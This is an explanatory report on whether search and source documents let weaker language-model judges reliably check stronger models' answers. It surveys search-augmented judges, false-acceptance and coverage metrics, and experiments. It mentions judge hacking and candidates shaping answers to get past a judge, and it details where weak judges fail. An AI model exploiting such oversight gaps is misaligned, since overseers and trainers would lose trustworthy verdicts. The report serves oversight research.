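# Does Retrieval Access Let Weaker Overseers Reliably Judge Stronger Models?

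## What is evidence-conditioned judging, and why might it help a weaker overseer?

In evidence-conditioned judging, the judge sees search results, documents or quotations before giving a verdict on an AI model's answer. In closed-book judging, the judge has only the question, the answer and its own memory. Developers now use language models for much of this checking because people cannot grade millions of answers. The grading model is often smaller and cheaper than the model that wrote the answer, so it may know less. Whether a search engine or a document can make up for that gap matters for everyday grading and for the longer-term problem of how people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are.

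Suppose a user asks a large language model what an obscure computer scientist works on. She has a few dozen citations and no encyclopedia entry. The model replies that she works on operating systems and names a paper as hers. A much smaller model must decide whether the reply is correct. Its training data barely mentioned her, if at all, and the reply is plausible because an operating-systems researcher could easily have written a paper with that title. The small model can't tell whether the reply is true or invented without more information. If it has a search tool, it can fetch her list of publications and check the reply against it.

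A model could plausibly invent an answer here. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 345 questions of nearly this form as part of a test of 201 models. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned) could not reliably name the subfield and one real piece of work for researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

In this example, the large model is the candidate model, whose answer is under review. The small model is the overseer, meaning the person or model whose verdict decides whether another model's output passes or earns a reward. An overseer is called a judge if it is a language model and a human judge if it is a person. A reward model is a judge whose score is used to train the candidate model. Its errors matter more because training can teach the candidate to produce more of the answers that the judge wrongly scored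 highly. Judge hacking is when a candidate raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by answering better.

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined it as the ability to give models reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective once models reach broadly human-level performance. They had human supervisors in mind. Later definitions are wider. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, refers to a "human (or otherwise weak) evaluator", which lets researchers study the problem with a small model as the supervisor. This makes experiments cheaper, but it assumes that a small model is weak in roughly the same way as a person,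 which may not be true.

### What the weaker overseer lacks

The capability gap is the difference in knowledge, access to information or reasoning between the candidate model and the overseer. We should consider these differences separately because looking things up helps with some more than others.

Li tested factual knowledge in 93 models with published sizes, using facts that ranged from famous to very obscure, and found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. Recall improved with model size and with the amount of literature on the topic, and in a core group of 16 models those two quantities alone explained 60% of the variation. A small judge faced with a rare subject is therefore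 at a disadvantage both because of its size and because less has been written about the subject.

Better training has quickly improved small models at other things, but apparently not at recalling facts. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no detectable gain in factual accuracy at a given size. Li argues that better methods can pack reasoning and instruction-following into fewer parameters, but a fact like the founding year of a student contest can't be derived from anything else, so the model has to use parameters to store it. If that is right, a future small judge could reason as well as today's large models and still not know the facts about an obscure scientist, so retrieval would remain useful.

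However, a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), models with 1 billion parameters had never stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for models with 27 billion. The strongest models tested had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. When they reasoned before answering, that share fell to 11–12%. A retrieved page therefore mostly supplies missing facts to a small judge, but may work more like a reminder for a large one.

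An overseer can also misjudge an answer because it hasn't seen the evidence the answer depends on. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question, though one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply, which looks like a careful refusal to guess, found no error in three separate runs. When the same judge could also see the passages, it flagged the error and cited the range. General knowledge about building costs would have helped little, because the error was in what the reply said about the passages. Kumar and colleagues connect this to the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory which implies that processing cannot recover a distinction missing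 from the input.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) treats unknown facts and unseen material as two forms of one limit, since in both cases the judge's input lacks something required for the verdict. Retrieval addresses both directly, but it helps with reasoning only indirectly. A judge can have the theorem, the textbook and the candidate's proof and still miss that one step does not follow. A search may turn up a published solution or a known counterexample, and the judge can then compare two texts instead of working out the problem. If nobody has published either, the judge still has to work out the problem itself.

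A convenient way to create a capability gap in an experiment is to let the stronger model read an article that is hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used this design for some tasks. For others (mathematics, logic, science questions), they gave both sides the same information, so that the two differed only in skill. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also preferred to pair generally stronger models with generally weaker judges, arguing that capability includes things like persuasion as well as access to a text. Giving the judge the hidden article closes a gap in access, so success in that setting is weak evidence that the article would help a judge that cannot follow the argument.

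### How the evidence reaches the judge

Evidence can reach the judge by three routes, which differ in who chooses it. In the first, the judge searches for itself. The simplest version, used in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), has a program send the user's question to a web search engine and add the top three results to the judge's prompt. More elaborate judges write their own queries, but a judge that knows little about a subject also searches it badly. The technical report on Yandex's language model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), gives this as one reason to keep training factual knowledge into models that have a search tool.

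Alternatively, the designer of the check gives the judge a fixed source, such as the three passages in the building-cost case, so the judge doesn't have to search for evidence. This requires someone to know in advance which text the answer should be consistent with, and for the obscure scientist, nobody may know.

The evidence can also come from the candidate model itself or from an opponent. In consultancy, one model argues to a judge for one answer, which may be right or wrong; in debate, two models argue for opposing answers. Kenton and colleagues let the arguing models quote from an article the judge couldn't see, and gave the judge a tool that checked whether each quotation was genuine. This lets the judge benefit from the stronger model's better knowledge of where to look. But the model selecting the quotations is arguing for a particular answer, and even a genuine quotation can mislead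 by leaving out the sentence after it.

### A simple model of the gain

Call evidence decisive if it settles the verdict for a judge who reads it correctly. Let *r* be the chance that the judge gets decisive evidence, *u* its accuracy when it does, and *b* its accuracy when it does not. Then

accuracy = *r*·*u* + (1 − *r*)·*b*

As a made-up example, suppose a judge working from memory is right in 60% of cases. With search, it finds decisive evidence in 80% of cases and reads that evidence correctly 90% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, it is right 55% of the time. Its accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.83, a gain of 23 percentage points. Search makes the task easier in most cases without making the judge more capable.

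*b* is set at 0.55, below the closed-book 0.60, because useless pages can do harm. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that adding documents without the answer lowered the score of Yandex's model on factual questions by 30–40% relative to its score with no documents, and that training on examples with irrelevant text reduced the fall to 10%. Kumar and colleagues found that two models were less accurate with irrelevant material than from memory, falling from 0.316 to 0.200 and from 0.446 to 0.204. Those models were answering questions, not judging answers, so the figures may not carry over, but a drop of five points seems a mild assumption. Even with that drop, and with *u* at 0.9, search gives better accuracy than memory once decisive evidence turns up in more than about one case in seven.

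Retrieval helps much less when some pages mislead the judge. A page about a different scientist with the same name, for example, pushes the judge towards the wrong verdict, which is worse than leaving it to guess. Suppose 50% of cases return decisive evidence, 30% return misleading pages and 20% return nothing useful, and the judge is right in 90%, 20% and 55% of these cases respectively. Accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.62, and nearly all of the gain from retrieval is gone. Each percentage point of cases that moves from decisive to misleading lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and at about 33% misleading the judge would do as well relying on memory.

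Real failures divide in much the same way. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, took questions that models with search had answered wrongly and checked whether the needed evidence was among the retrieved pages, which corresponds to *r*. They then reran the model on the correct evidence alone, counting a failure as misreading, and again with the other pages put back, counting a new failure as distraction. For the two best systems, more failures arose after retrieval than during it, and most of those later failures came from distraction. So *u* depends on the other pages retrieved as well as on the judge.

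The formula compares a judge with its own unaided performance and omits the stronger model. Hu and colleagues' tests of 13 models with and without search show why that omission matters. Search raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, from 16.7% to 40.3%, well above the 26.4% that the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 achieved from memory. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached 49.3% with search, so the gap between the two models barely narrowed, from 9.7 points when neither could search to 9.0 points when both could. Checking an answer may be easier than producing one, so a judge need not match the candidate model to be useful, but a comparison in which only the weaker model can search overstates the benefit of retrieval.

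### What would make a verdict reliable

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the most common measure, but it can be a poor one for oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge accepts whatever the stronger model says. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the model they tested chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score above 90% while providing no oversight.

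Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of wrong answers that the judge flags and the share of right answers that it leaves alone. OpenTrust gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a collection of claims with their source texts, and found that their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

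The most dangerous error is a false acceptance, in which the overseer passes a wrong answer as correct. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that get through, and it can differ greatly between two judges with the same accuracy. For example, given 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, a lenient judge might pass 78 of the right answers and catch 5 of the wrong ones, while a strict judge passes 66 and catches 17. Both give 83 correct verdicts, but the false acceptance rate is 75% for the lenient judge and 15% for the strict one. If the verdicts serve as training rewards, the lenient judge rewards the candidate model for three of every four wrong answers.

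A judge may also decline to answer. Coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict, and an error rate means little without it, since a judge can keep its error rate low by ruling only on easy cases. Badshah and colleagues report both measures for a 4-billion-parameter judge checking a 70-billion-parameter model's answers to short factual questions. They required that at most 20% of the judge's verdicts be wrong. Under that limit, it could rule on 5% of cases from memory and 35% with web search as a fallback, which still left about two-thirds of cases without a verdict.

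A reliable overseer needs a stated limit on false acceptances and enough coverage to be useful. The limit must hold for the obscure scientist as well as the famous one, and even when the candidate model shapes its answers to get past the judge. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) requires the chance of accepting a false claim to stay below a chosen level whatever strategy the stronger party adopts, because good average performance can hide systematic failures that such a party could exploit. Its example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the organizer picks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and checks it against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/*J*, however persuasively the model defends it. Nobody can calculate the corresponding probability for a web search about the obscure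 scientist, because it depends on what happens to be online, how the search engine ranks it, and how the candidate model worded its answer.

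## How does a judge with search reach a verdict?

Most judges with search follow similar steps. They split an answer into claims, write search queries, retrieve and read the results, decide whether to search again, label each claim, and combine the labels into a verdict. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) describes a well-known example, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which researchers still use as a baseline.

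Suppose the obscure computer scientist is named Ilse Marwick, and the candidate model writes, "Ilse Marwick works on operating systems. She wrote the paper 'Lazy Page Reclaim on Small Devices'." The judge has two claims to check, and its searches for evidence of the second will find nothing.

### Splitting the answer into claims

SAFE first has a language model break the answer into single facts. The model then rewrites each fact to make sense by itself, because nobody can check "She wrote the paper" without knowing who "she" is. That fact becomes "The computer scientist Ilse Marwick wrote the paper 'Lazy Page Reclaim on Small Devices'." Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that an earlier checker, FActScore, skipped the rewriting and could end up with a fact like "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which doesn't identify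 the film. SAFE also discards facts that seem irrelevant to the question. Zhao and colleagues left this filter out of their own checker, partly because earlier research had found that it removes relevant facts too.

Mistakes in splitting an answer into claims are hard to undo because the later steps work only from the list of claims. You et al. call this upstream lock-in. If the splitter drops Marwick's paper, no search will test it. Splitting too finely also causes trouble. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) re-tested SAFE and several similar systems, and most of them matched the annotators' list of claims much less well on an unfamiliar dataset. The inspected cases suggested that the systems were extracting too many tiny or redundant claims. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.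 A judge could catch a bad split by rereading the original answer next to the labels, but a program that only counts labels cannot.

### Writing the query

The judge can take its search terms from the question or from the proposed answer. A search for "Ilse Marwick research" doesn't assume that the candidate model is right, but the results may not mention the paper. A search for the exact title tests the second claim directly, but it lets the candidate's answer determine what the judge reads.

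Search agents can become much less accurate when they start from a wrong hypothesis. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a wrong hypothesis before they searched, in test worlds with balanced sets of sources for the wrong answer and the right one. The effect varied widely between agents, but accuracy fell by as much as 43.5 percentage points. Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis did not reliably help, since opening more counter-evidence did not necessarily make their answers more accurate. These agents were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that starts from the candidate's answer is in much the same position.

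*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports a much smaller effect. Slanted prompts changed about half of the documents that a Llama 3.1 fact-checker retrieved, but shifted its final verdicts by only 0–4%. The effect may be smaller because the fact-checker gave its verdict in a separate step, while the search agents carried the wrong hypothesis through to their answers.

*SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) combines the two kinds of search. The judge writes its first query from the question alone, then uses later queries to find information it still needs to check the answer. But even the first query can contain a guess. SAGE's prompt gives an example question about the year of the Apollo 11 moon landing, and the sample query already includes "1969". A judge that follows this example will put its own answer into the search query.

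A query can also be too broad to settle the claim. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". A search returns pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, so the judge can easily misread the year. Their judge was right about 80.4% of the claims it had marked as low-confidence, but only 67.3% of the medium-confidence ones. They suggest that unfamiliar names and technical terms lead to narrower queries and better-matched evidence. A claim about Marwick may therefore be easier to check by searching than one about Einstein, if someone has written about her.

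Some designers try to keep a single bad query from misleading the judge. In *FactSearch*, Fang and Mackenzie (2026) have the judge write two queries per claim to reduce confirmation bias. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) describes fact-checking agents given written guidance, based on human expertise, that requires a search for counter-evidence and lists query styles to avoid.

A later step can often catch a bad query because the results are visibly off-topic. Bad queries also seem to explain only some of SAGE's failures. In 100 cases where SAGE disagreed with human annotators, Badshah and colleagues found 77 of the first queries on-topic and sufficient, 15 partly sufficient and 8 off-topic.

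### Retrieving and reading the results

Suppose the first search finds Marwick's university page. Search engines usually show a title, an address and a few lines of text, called a snippet. The snippet might read "Dr Marwick is a member of the systems group and works on" and then break off. The full page would show whether the first claim is true, but many judges never open it.

In *Give Me More Details* (2023), people who examined real claims found that only 46% of snippets contained enough information to verify the claim, compared with 82% of full documents. The gap was smaller in how often people labelled the claims correctly, which suggests that readers often guess right from a snippet that doesn't settle the matter. This may be why a fact-checking system in *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024) scored almost as well with snippets as with longer passages. Lucky guesses raise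 benchmark scores, but an overseer can't rely on them when the candidate model's wrong answers are as plausible as its right ones.

Full pages are long, and many websites block automated readers. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a compromise in which a program downloads the pages, ranks their paragraphs by relevance and passes the best five to the judge. Telling the judge where a text came from also helps. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* reports lower accuracy when the system's input left out each document's title, site and date.

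Retrieval is often the weakest step. When Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, 2026) replaced the retrieved evidence with evidence that annotators had marked as relevant, accuracy rose by 14–22 percentage points. The judge can sometimes notice that decisive evidence is missing and search again, but it is less likely to notice that it has misread a page. In Badshah and colleagues' 100 disagreements, faulty reasoning about accurate evidence caused the largest group of errors (32%), while incomplete evidence caused 15%.

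### Deciding whether to search again

The judge has now confirmed that Marwick works on operating systems, but has found nothing about the paper.

SAFE runs a fixed number of searches per claim, five by default. Zheng and colleagues count up to 13 calls to language models and search engines for one claim, including those for rewriting it, checking its relevance and reaching a verdict. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took about 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer. On 786 facts from biographies, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 84.5% of the time. Their own checker agreed 89.3% of the time, although it compares each fact with a single Wikipedia page and runs one web search only if the page doesn't support the fact. They think the Wikipedia page gives more context than search snippets, and that SAFE's extra searches mostly return duplicates and distracting text.

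SAGE makes each search depend on the previous one. The judge writes a query, receives up to three snippets and summarizes them. It then writes a short reflection on whether the summary supports the answer, contradicts it or is inconclusive, and on what information is still missing. The query, summary and reflection go into a memory, which the judge uses to write the next query. After three rounds, it reads the whole memory and rules the answer right or wrong.

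For Marwick, the judge's first reflection would be that nothing found so far mentions the paper. The second query might then be the exact title, which returns papers on memory management by other people, and the third might be for her list of publications. Because the memory holds the summaries but not the snippets, the final step can't recover a decisive detail that a summary leaves out, although another search might.

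Badshah and colleagues tested SAGE on 300 questions from each of five datasets. For two of them, three graduate researchers also labelled the answers with reference answers in view. AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several sources. The main measure was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement with the human majority and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers, the values of κ were:

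| Dataset | No search | One search | One search with summary and reflection | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| HotpotQA | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

A single plain search produced about half of the total gain on AmbigQA and more than 60% of it on HotpotQA. The rest came from reflection and further rounds. A fourth round lowered performance because the additional text was often redundant or irrelevant. The search engine also affected κ, which was 0.91 with Serper, 0.85 with Brave and 0.70 with Tavily in three-round runs on AmbigQA.

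GPT-3.5 judging the stronger GPT-4o-mini is a more relevant test than a model judging its own answers, where there is no capability gap. Search greatly improved GPT-3.5's judgments, raising κ from 0.24 to 0.60 on AmbigQA and from 0.17 to 0.54 on HotpotQA. But GPT-4o-mini reached 0.91 and 0.70 when judging the same answers, which were its own, with the same search tool. Searching in rounds requires the judge to write queries, summarize, reflect and reason, and a weaker model does all of these less well.

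*TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) had already described nearly the same procedure. In its tests, GPT-3.5 accepted 81% of its own AmbigQA answers when it judged from memory and 64% when it used search, while a word-overlap comparison with the reference answers gave a score of 63%. Search made the judge less lenient, but a judge can accept the right number of answers and still accept the wrong ones, so the agreement with human labels is better evidence.

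*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets the judge give a verdict as soon as it is confident, rather than after a fixed number of rounds. This cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 on average, with slightly better performance than the other systems tested. However, the judge was sometimes confident without good reason, and it tended to repeat nearly identical queries. Xie and colleagues tried requiring at least one search, and ending the process when successive queries or results became too similar. The second rule saves money, but it may end the search on an obscure subject before the claim is settled.

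### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the third search finds a list of Marwick's publications that ends in 2009 and doesn't include the paper. The candidate model may have invented the paper, or it may be a later workshop paper that nobody put online.

What this silence means depends on how likely the search was to find a real paper. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true before the search, and *d* the probability that the search finds supporting evidence if the claim is true. If we assume that a search never finds support for a false claim, then

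P(true | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Take *p* = 0.5. For a famous researcher whose papers are all online, *d* might be 0.95, and a failed search lowers the probability that the paper exists to about 5%. For Marwick, *d* might be 0.3, and the probability falls only to 41%. The judge sees the same empty results in both cases, but should be nearly certain that the paper doesn't exist only in the first.

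A system with only two labels can't record this difference. *FactAlign* (2024) follows SAFE's design and uses the verdicts to train models. It labels each claim Supported or Not Supported, so a failed search counts against the claim. This should limit false acceptances, but it also penalizes true statements about obscure subjects. *VeriFact* adds a third label, Undecided, which is more accurate for Marwick's paper but lowers coverage, and someone still has to decide what to do with the claim.

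SAGE also has to rule an answer right or wrong. In 13% of the disagreements that Badshah and colleagues reviewed, the evidence was ambiguous or inconclusive, and the judge relied on its memory and made up a justification. Benchmarks can hide this problem. Xie and colleagues removed the claims labelled "not supported" from two of their four test sets to focus on clear-cut cases, so their results on those two sets show little about what a judge does when the evidence is missing.

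A judge that can label claims Not Supported is not necessarily strict. Zheng and colleagues ran SAFE with GPT-4.1 on human-labelled claims, and it accepted 65.6% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4.1 without search accepted 61.5%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the test scored only claims that matched the human list and SAFE's way of splitting answers produced fewer matches. Three other search systems accepted 47–50%. SAFE's result is much worse than one might expect from its 84.5% agreement on biographies, because a high agreement rate, like high accuracy, can hide many false acceptances.

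### Combining the verdicts

The judge now has one supported claim and one with no evidence. If it reports the share of supported claims, Marwick's answer scores 50%. If it requires support for every claim, the answer fails. If it uses an Undecided label, it may give no overall verdict.

A score averaged over all of an answer's claims can hide an error in the main one. Fang and Mackenzie show FactSearch checking an answer about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. The answer says that Jupiter is less dense, then gives densities that show the opposite. FactSearch correctly flagged the main claim as false, but gave the whole answer a factuality score of 60%. A user who saw only the score would not know that the main claim was wrong.

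Requiring every claim to pass avoids this, but then small error rates add up. In a test of 50 answers averaging 3.2 claims each, FactSearch with GPT-5.2 labelled 92.7% of claims correctly but only 82% of whole answers. If its errors were independent, it would label every claim correctly in about 0.927^3.2 = 78% of answers. The share of whole answers labelled correctly can be higher because a judge may reject a false answer for the wrong reason. For an answer with 20 claims, the same calculation gives 22%.

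The judge could instead assess the whole answer at once. Zhang (2026) compared the two approaches in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. Zhang gave the judges a reference answer, so differences in search could not affect the comparison. One set of instructions was to split the candidate's answer into claims and check each one. Another was to assess the whole answer for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.

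Judges were better at noticing omissions when they assessed the whole answer than when they assessed it claim by claim. On ASQA, a dataset in which half of the test answers were incomplete, whole-answer judging was right in 70–85% of cases, compared with 55–78% for claim-by-claim judging. When GPT-4.1 judged claim by claim, it identified only 16% of the incomplete answers. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, and checking those claims doesn't show what the answer left out. Splitting the reference answer instead, and checking whether the candidate answer covered each part, raised accuracy to 87–98%.

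On TruthfulQA, by contrast, where the wrong answers are mostly common misconceptions, claim-by-claim judging was right in 96–98% of cases and whole-answer judging in 93–97%. The ranking on ASQA also depends on what counts as an error. Zhang created the incomplete answers automatically, by keeping half of the reference's short answers. When Zhang labelled 60 examples by hand and accepted some answers that were correct but not exhaustive, claim-by-claim judging came out slightly ahead. Claim-by-claim judging is therefore reasonable for catching false statements but poor for catching omissions.

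Claim-by-claim judging can also miss errors in how the claims fit together. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a test set of texts in which each claim is correct but the overall story is false. To catch these errors, the judge would have to reread the whole answer after checking its parts.

### What makes a judge agentic

Researchers often call judges like SAGE "agentic". You and colleagues define an agentic judge as one that carries out explicit checks and uses their results. At least one check must obtain evidence, verify a specific point, or reconsider a judgment in light of another check's findings. Repeating the same overall score doesn't count. They write the process as

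*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *s*ₜ),  *o*ₜ = Ω(*a*ₜ),  *s*ₜ₊₁ = *u*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ),  *ŷ* = *g*(*s*_T)

Here *s*ₜ is what the judge sees at step *t*, including the answer and the judge's findings so far. The policy π selects an action *a*ₜ, such as a search for the title of Marwick's paper, and Ω returns the result *o*ₜ. The update *u* adds this result to the findings. After *T* steps, *g* turns the findings into the verdict *ŷ*.

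SAFE counts as agentic under this definition even though its steps are fixed in advance, because it obtains evidence and bases its verdict on that evidence. Five judges that score an answer separately and then vote do not qualify, however many model calls they use. A judge that reads a supplied article and gives a score in one pass does not qualify either, although this is still evidence-conditioned judging.

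Agentic judges differ in how much their findings can change the search. SAFE fixes the number of searches. SAGE fixes the number of rounds, but each reflection affects the next query. In FIRE, the findings also determine *T*, the point at which the judge stops. This saves searches on easy claims and allows more on hard ones, but the result then depends on how well the judge can tell when it has enough evidence. You et al. caution that a rule for stopping when the evidence seems sufficient does not show that the judge's confidence is well calibrated. A judge could read on Marwick's university page that she works on operating systems, stop there, and accept the answer without looking for the paper.

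## How much does seeing the evidence improve a judge?

Researchers can measure how much evidence helps a judge by having it check the same answers with and without the relevant source. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho did this on public datasets and reported the results in October 2026. They kept the model, instructions and scoring the same, so the differences in the verdicts come almost entirely from the source. Their judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

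Seeing the source improved judging a lot, more than using a better judge did. But the judge didn't have to find the source, and many of the questions were nearly impossible to answer without it. The gains are much less consistent when judges have to search for evidence or use other tools to get it.

### The same judge with and without the source

LLM-AggreFact pairs claims with documents and includes human labels for whether each document supports its claim. On 1,100 of these claims, the judges' balanced accuracy rose from below 0.6 without the document to nearly 0.8 with it. Even the worst judge with the document did far better than the best judge without it.

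RAGTruth is a harder test. It contains answers that AI assistants wrote from retrieved passages, and human annotators marked the errors. The judges had to quote the wrong text, and their score was

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the quoted text that annotators had marked as wrong, and *R* is the share of the marked text that the judge quoted.

| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
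|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Gemini with the source beat Opus without it, so a cheap judge that can see the source may be a better overseer than an expensive one that can't. But Opus gained the most from the source, which widened its lead over Gemini from 0.024 to 0.140. On LLM-AggreFact, the three judges scored within 0.02 of one another when given the document, perhaps because a yes-or-no verdict on one claim is easier than picking out the wrong words in a whole answer.

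A judge that scores higher with the evidence can still let many errors through. On LLM-AggreFact, Gemini wrongly flagged 43% of supported claims without the right document and 15% with it. These figures and its balanced accuracy imply that it passed about 42% of unsupported claims without the document and 26% with it.

On FRANK, a set of news summaries, seeing the source article raised Gemini's false acceptance rate from 7% to 16%. Without the article, Gemini flagged 93% of the wrong sentences and 80% of the correct ones. With it, Gemini flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones. Balanced accuracy still rose from 0.565 to 0.769 because Gemini rejected far fewer correct sentences. Gemini is more useful with the article despite accepting more errors, because a judge that rejects 80% of correct sentences is impractical.

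The measured benefit of seeing the source also depends on what counts as finding an error. In a larger RAGTruth test with 562 marked errors, a small language model decided whether each of the judge's complaints pointed to a marked error. By this measure, Gemini found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. When any overlap between Gemini's quotations and the marked text counted, it found 95% without the source and 92% with it, because it quoted so much of each answer when it lacked the source. The F1 scores above avoid this problem because they penalize unnecessary quotation.

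A judge may not need to be very capable if it has the source. Kumar and colleagues also built a checker from a small model that only decides whether one statement follows from another. On 390 RAGTruth answers, it found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini, and raised fewer false alarms. But on summaries that reword their source, it wrongly flagged 92% of the correct ones. A weak overseer might therefore do well only when the answer stays close to the wording of the evidence.

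### Which text helps the judge

On 166 RAGTruth answers, a judge that saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the full source. It also raised more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer compared with 3.36. This is encouraging for judges that read short extracts, but a program can only pick out the best sentences if it already has the right document.

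How the judge used the source also mattered. When the judge had to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge still found almost as many errors. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging lowered its balanced accuracy on long documents from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful. This might be a concern for judges like SAGE, which keep summaries of search results and discard the original text.

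Irrelevant documents did little harm when the judge also had the right source. Adding as many as ten lowered the share of errors the judge found by 2 to 5 percentage points. But when the judge saw only the source for a different answer, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The share of real errors it found also rose, from 61% to 76%, but apparently only because it flagged more overall. With the right source, it found 92% of errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer.

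On FRANK, showing the judge a correct answer instead of the source did not help, although it would be convenient because many evaluation systems already store one for each question. Balanced accuracy was 0.552 with a human-written reference summary and 0.565 with neither the summary nor the article. Adding the reference to the article lowered it from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge apparently treated facts missing from the reference as errors, even though two good summaries of one article can mention different facts.

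Reference answers worked well when a question had only one correct answer. HaluEval QA pairs each question with a correct answer and an invented one. Balanced accuracy on this dataset was 0.645 with only the question and the answer, 0.852 with a supporting text, and 0.919 with the reference answer. However, a reference summary can't show whether a different summary is faithful to the article.

On the same dataset, the measured gain from the supporting text depends on what the judge sees without it. When Kumar and colleagues hid the question as well as the source, balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790. The supporting text therefore improves balanced accuracy by 0.21 over the judge that saw the question, but by only 0.06 over the judge that saw just the answer. The judge rejected 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it didn't. It may have come up with its own answer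 and rejected anything different. The instructions also differed slightly, so the question may not explain the whole change.

### What happens when a model revises its answer

A judge's mistakes matter more if another model acts on them. Kumar and colleagues gave the judges' complaints to the models that had written the answers and asked for revisions. The feedback judge was Gemini. They scored the revisions without a judge. The table shows the share of requirements met on IFEval, which tests instructions such as length limits, and the share of correct answers on HaluEval QA and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

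| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval QA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Told exactly what had failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, feedback from the judge without the source was worse than no feedback. Given this feedback, the models fixed 90 unmet requirements and broke 331 that they had already met. When they were only told to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. In a smaller test, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round of feedback and revision, and to 68% after three.

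However, this test was very unfavorable to the judge because the "source" on IFEval is the instruction itself, so the judge had to criticize a response without knowing what the user had asked for. In a follow-up test, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements, such as length and format, as if those were in a hidden system prompt. Acting on its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

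HaluEval QA is closer to ordinary fact-checking, because the judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting text. The judge's feedback lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 73%, but simply telling the model to revise lowered it to 74%. The feedback therefore didn't help, though it may have done no more harm than asking for a revision.

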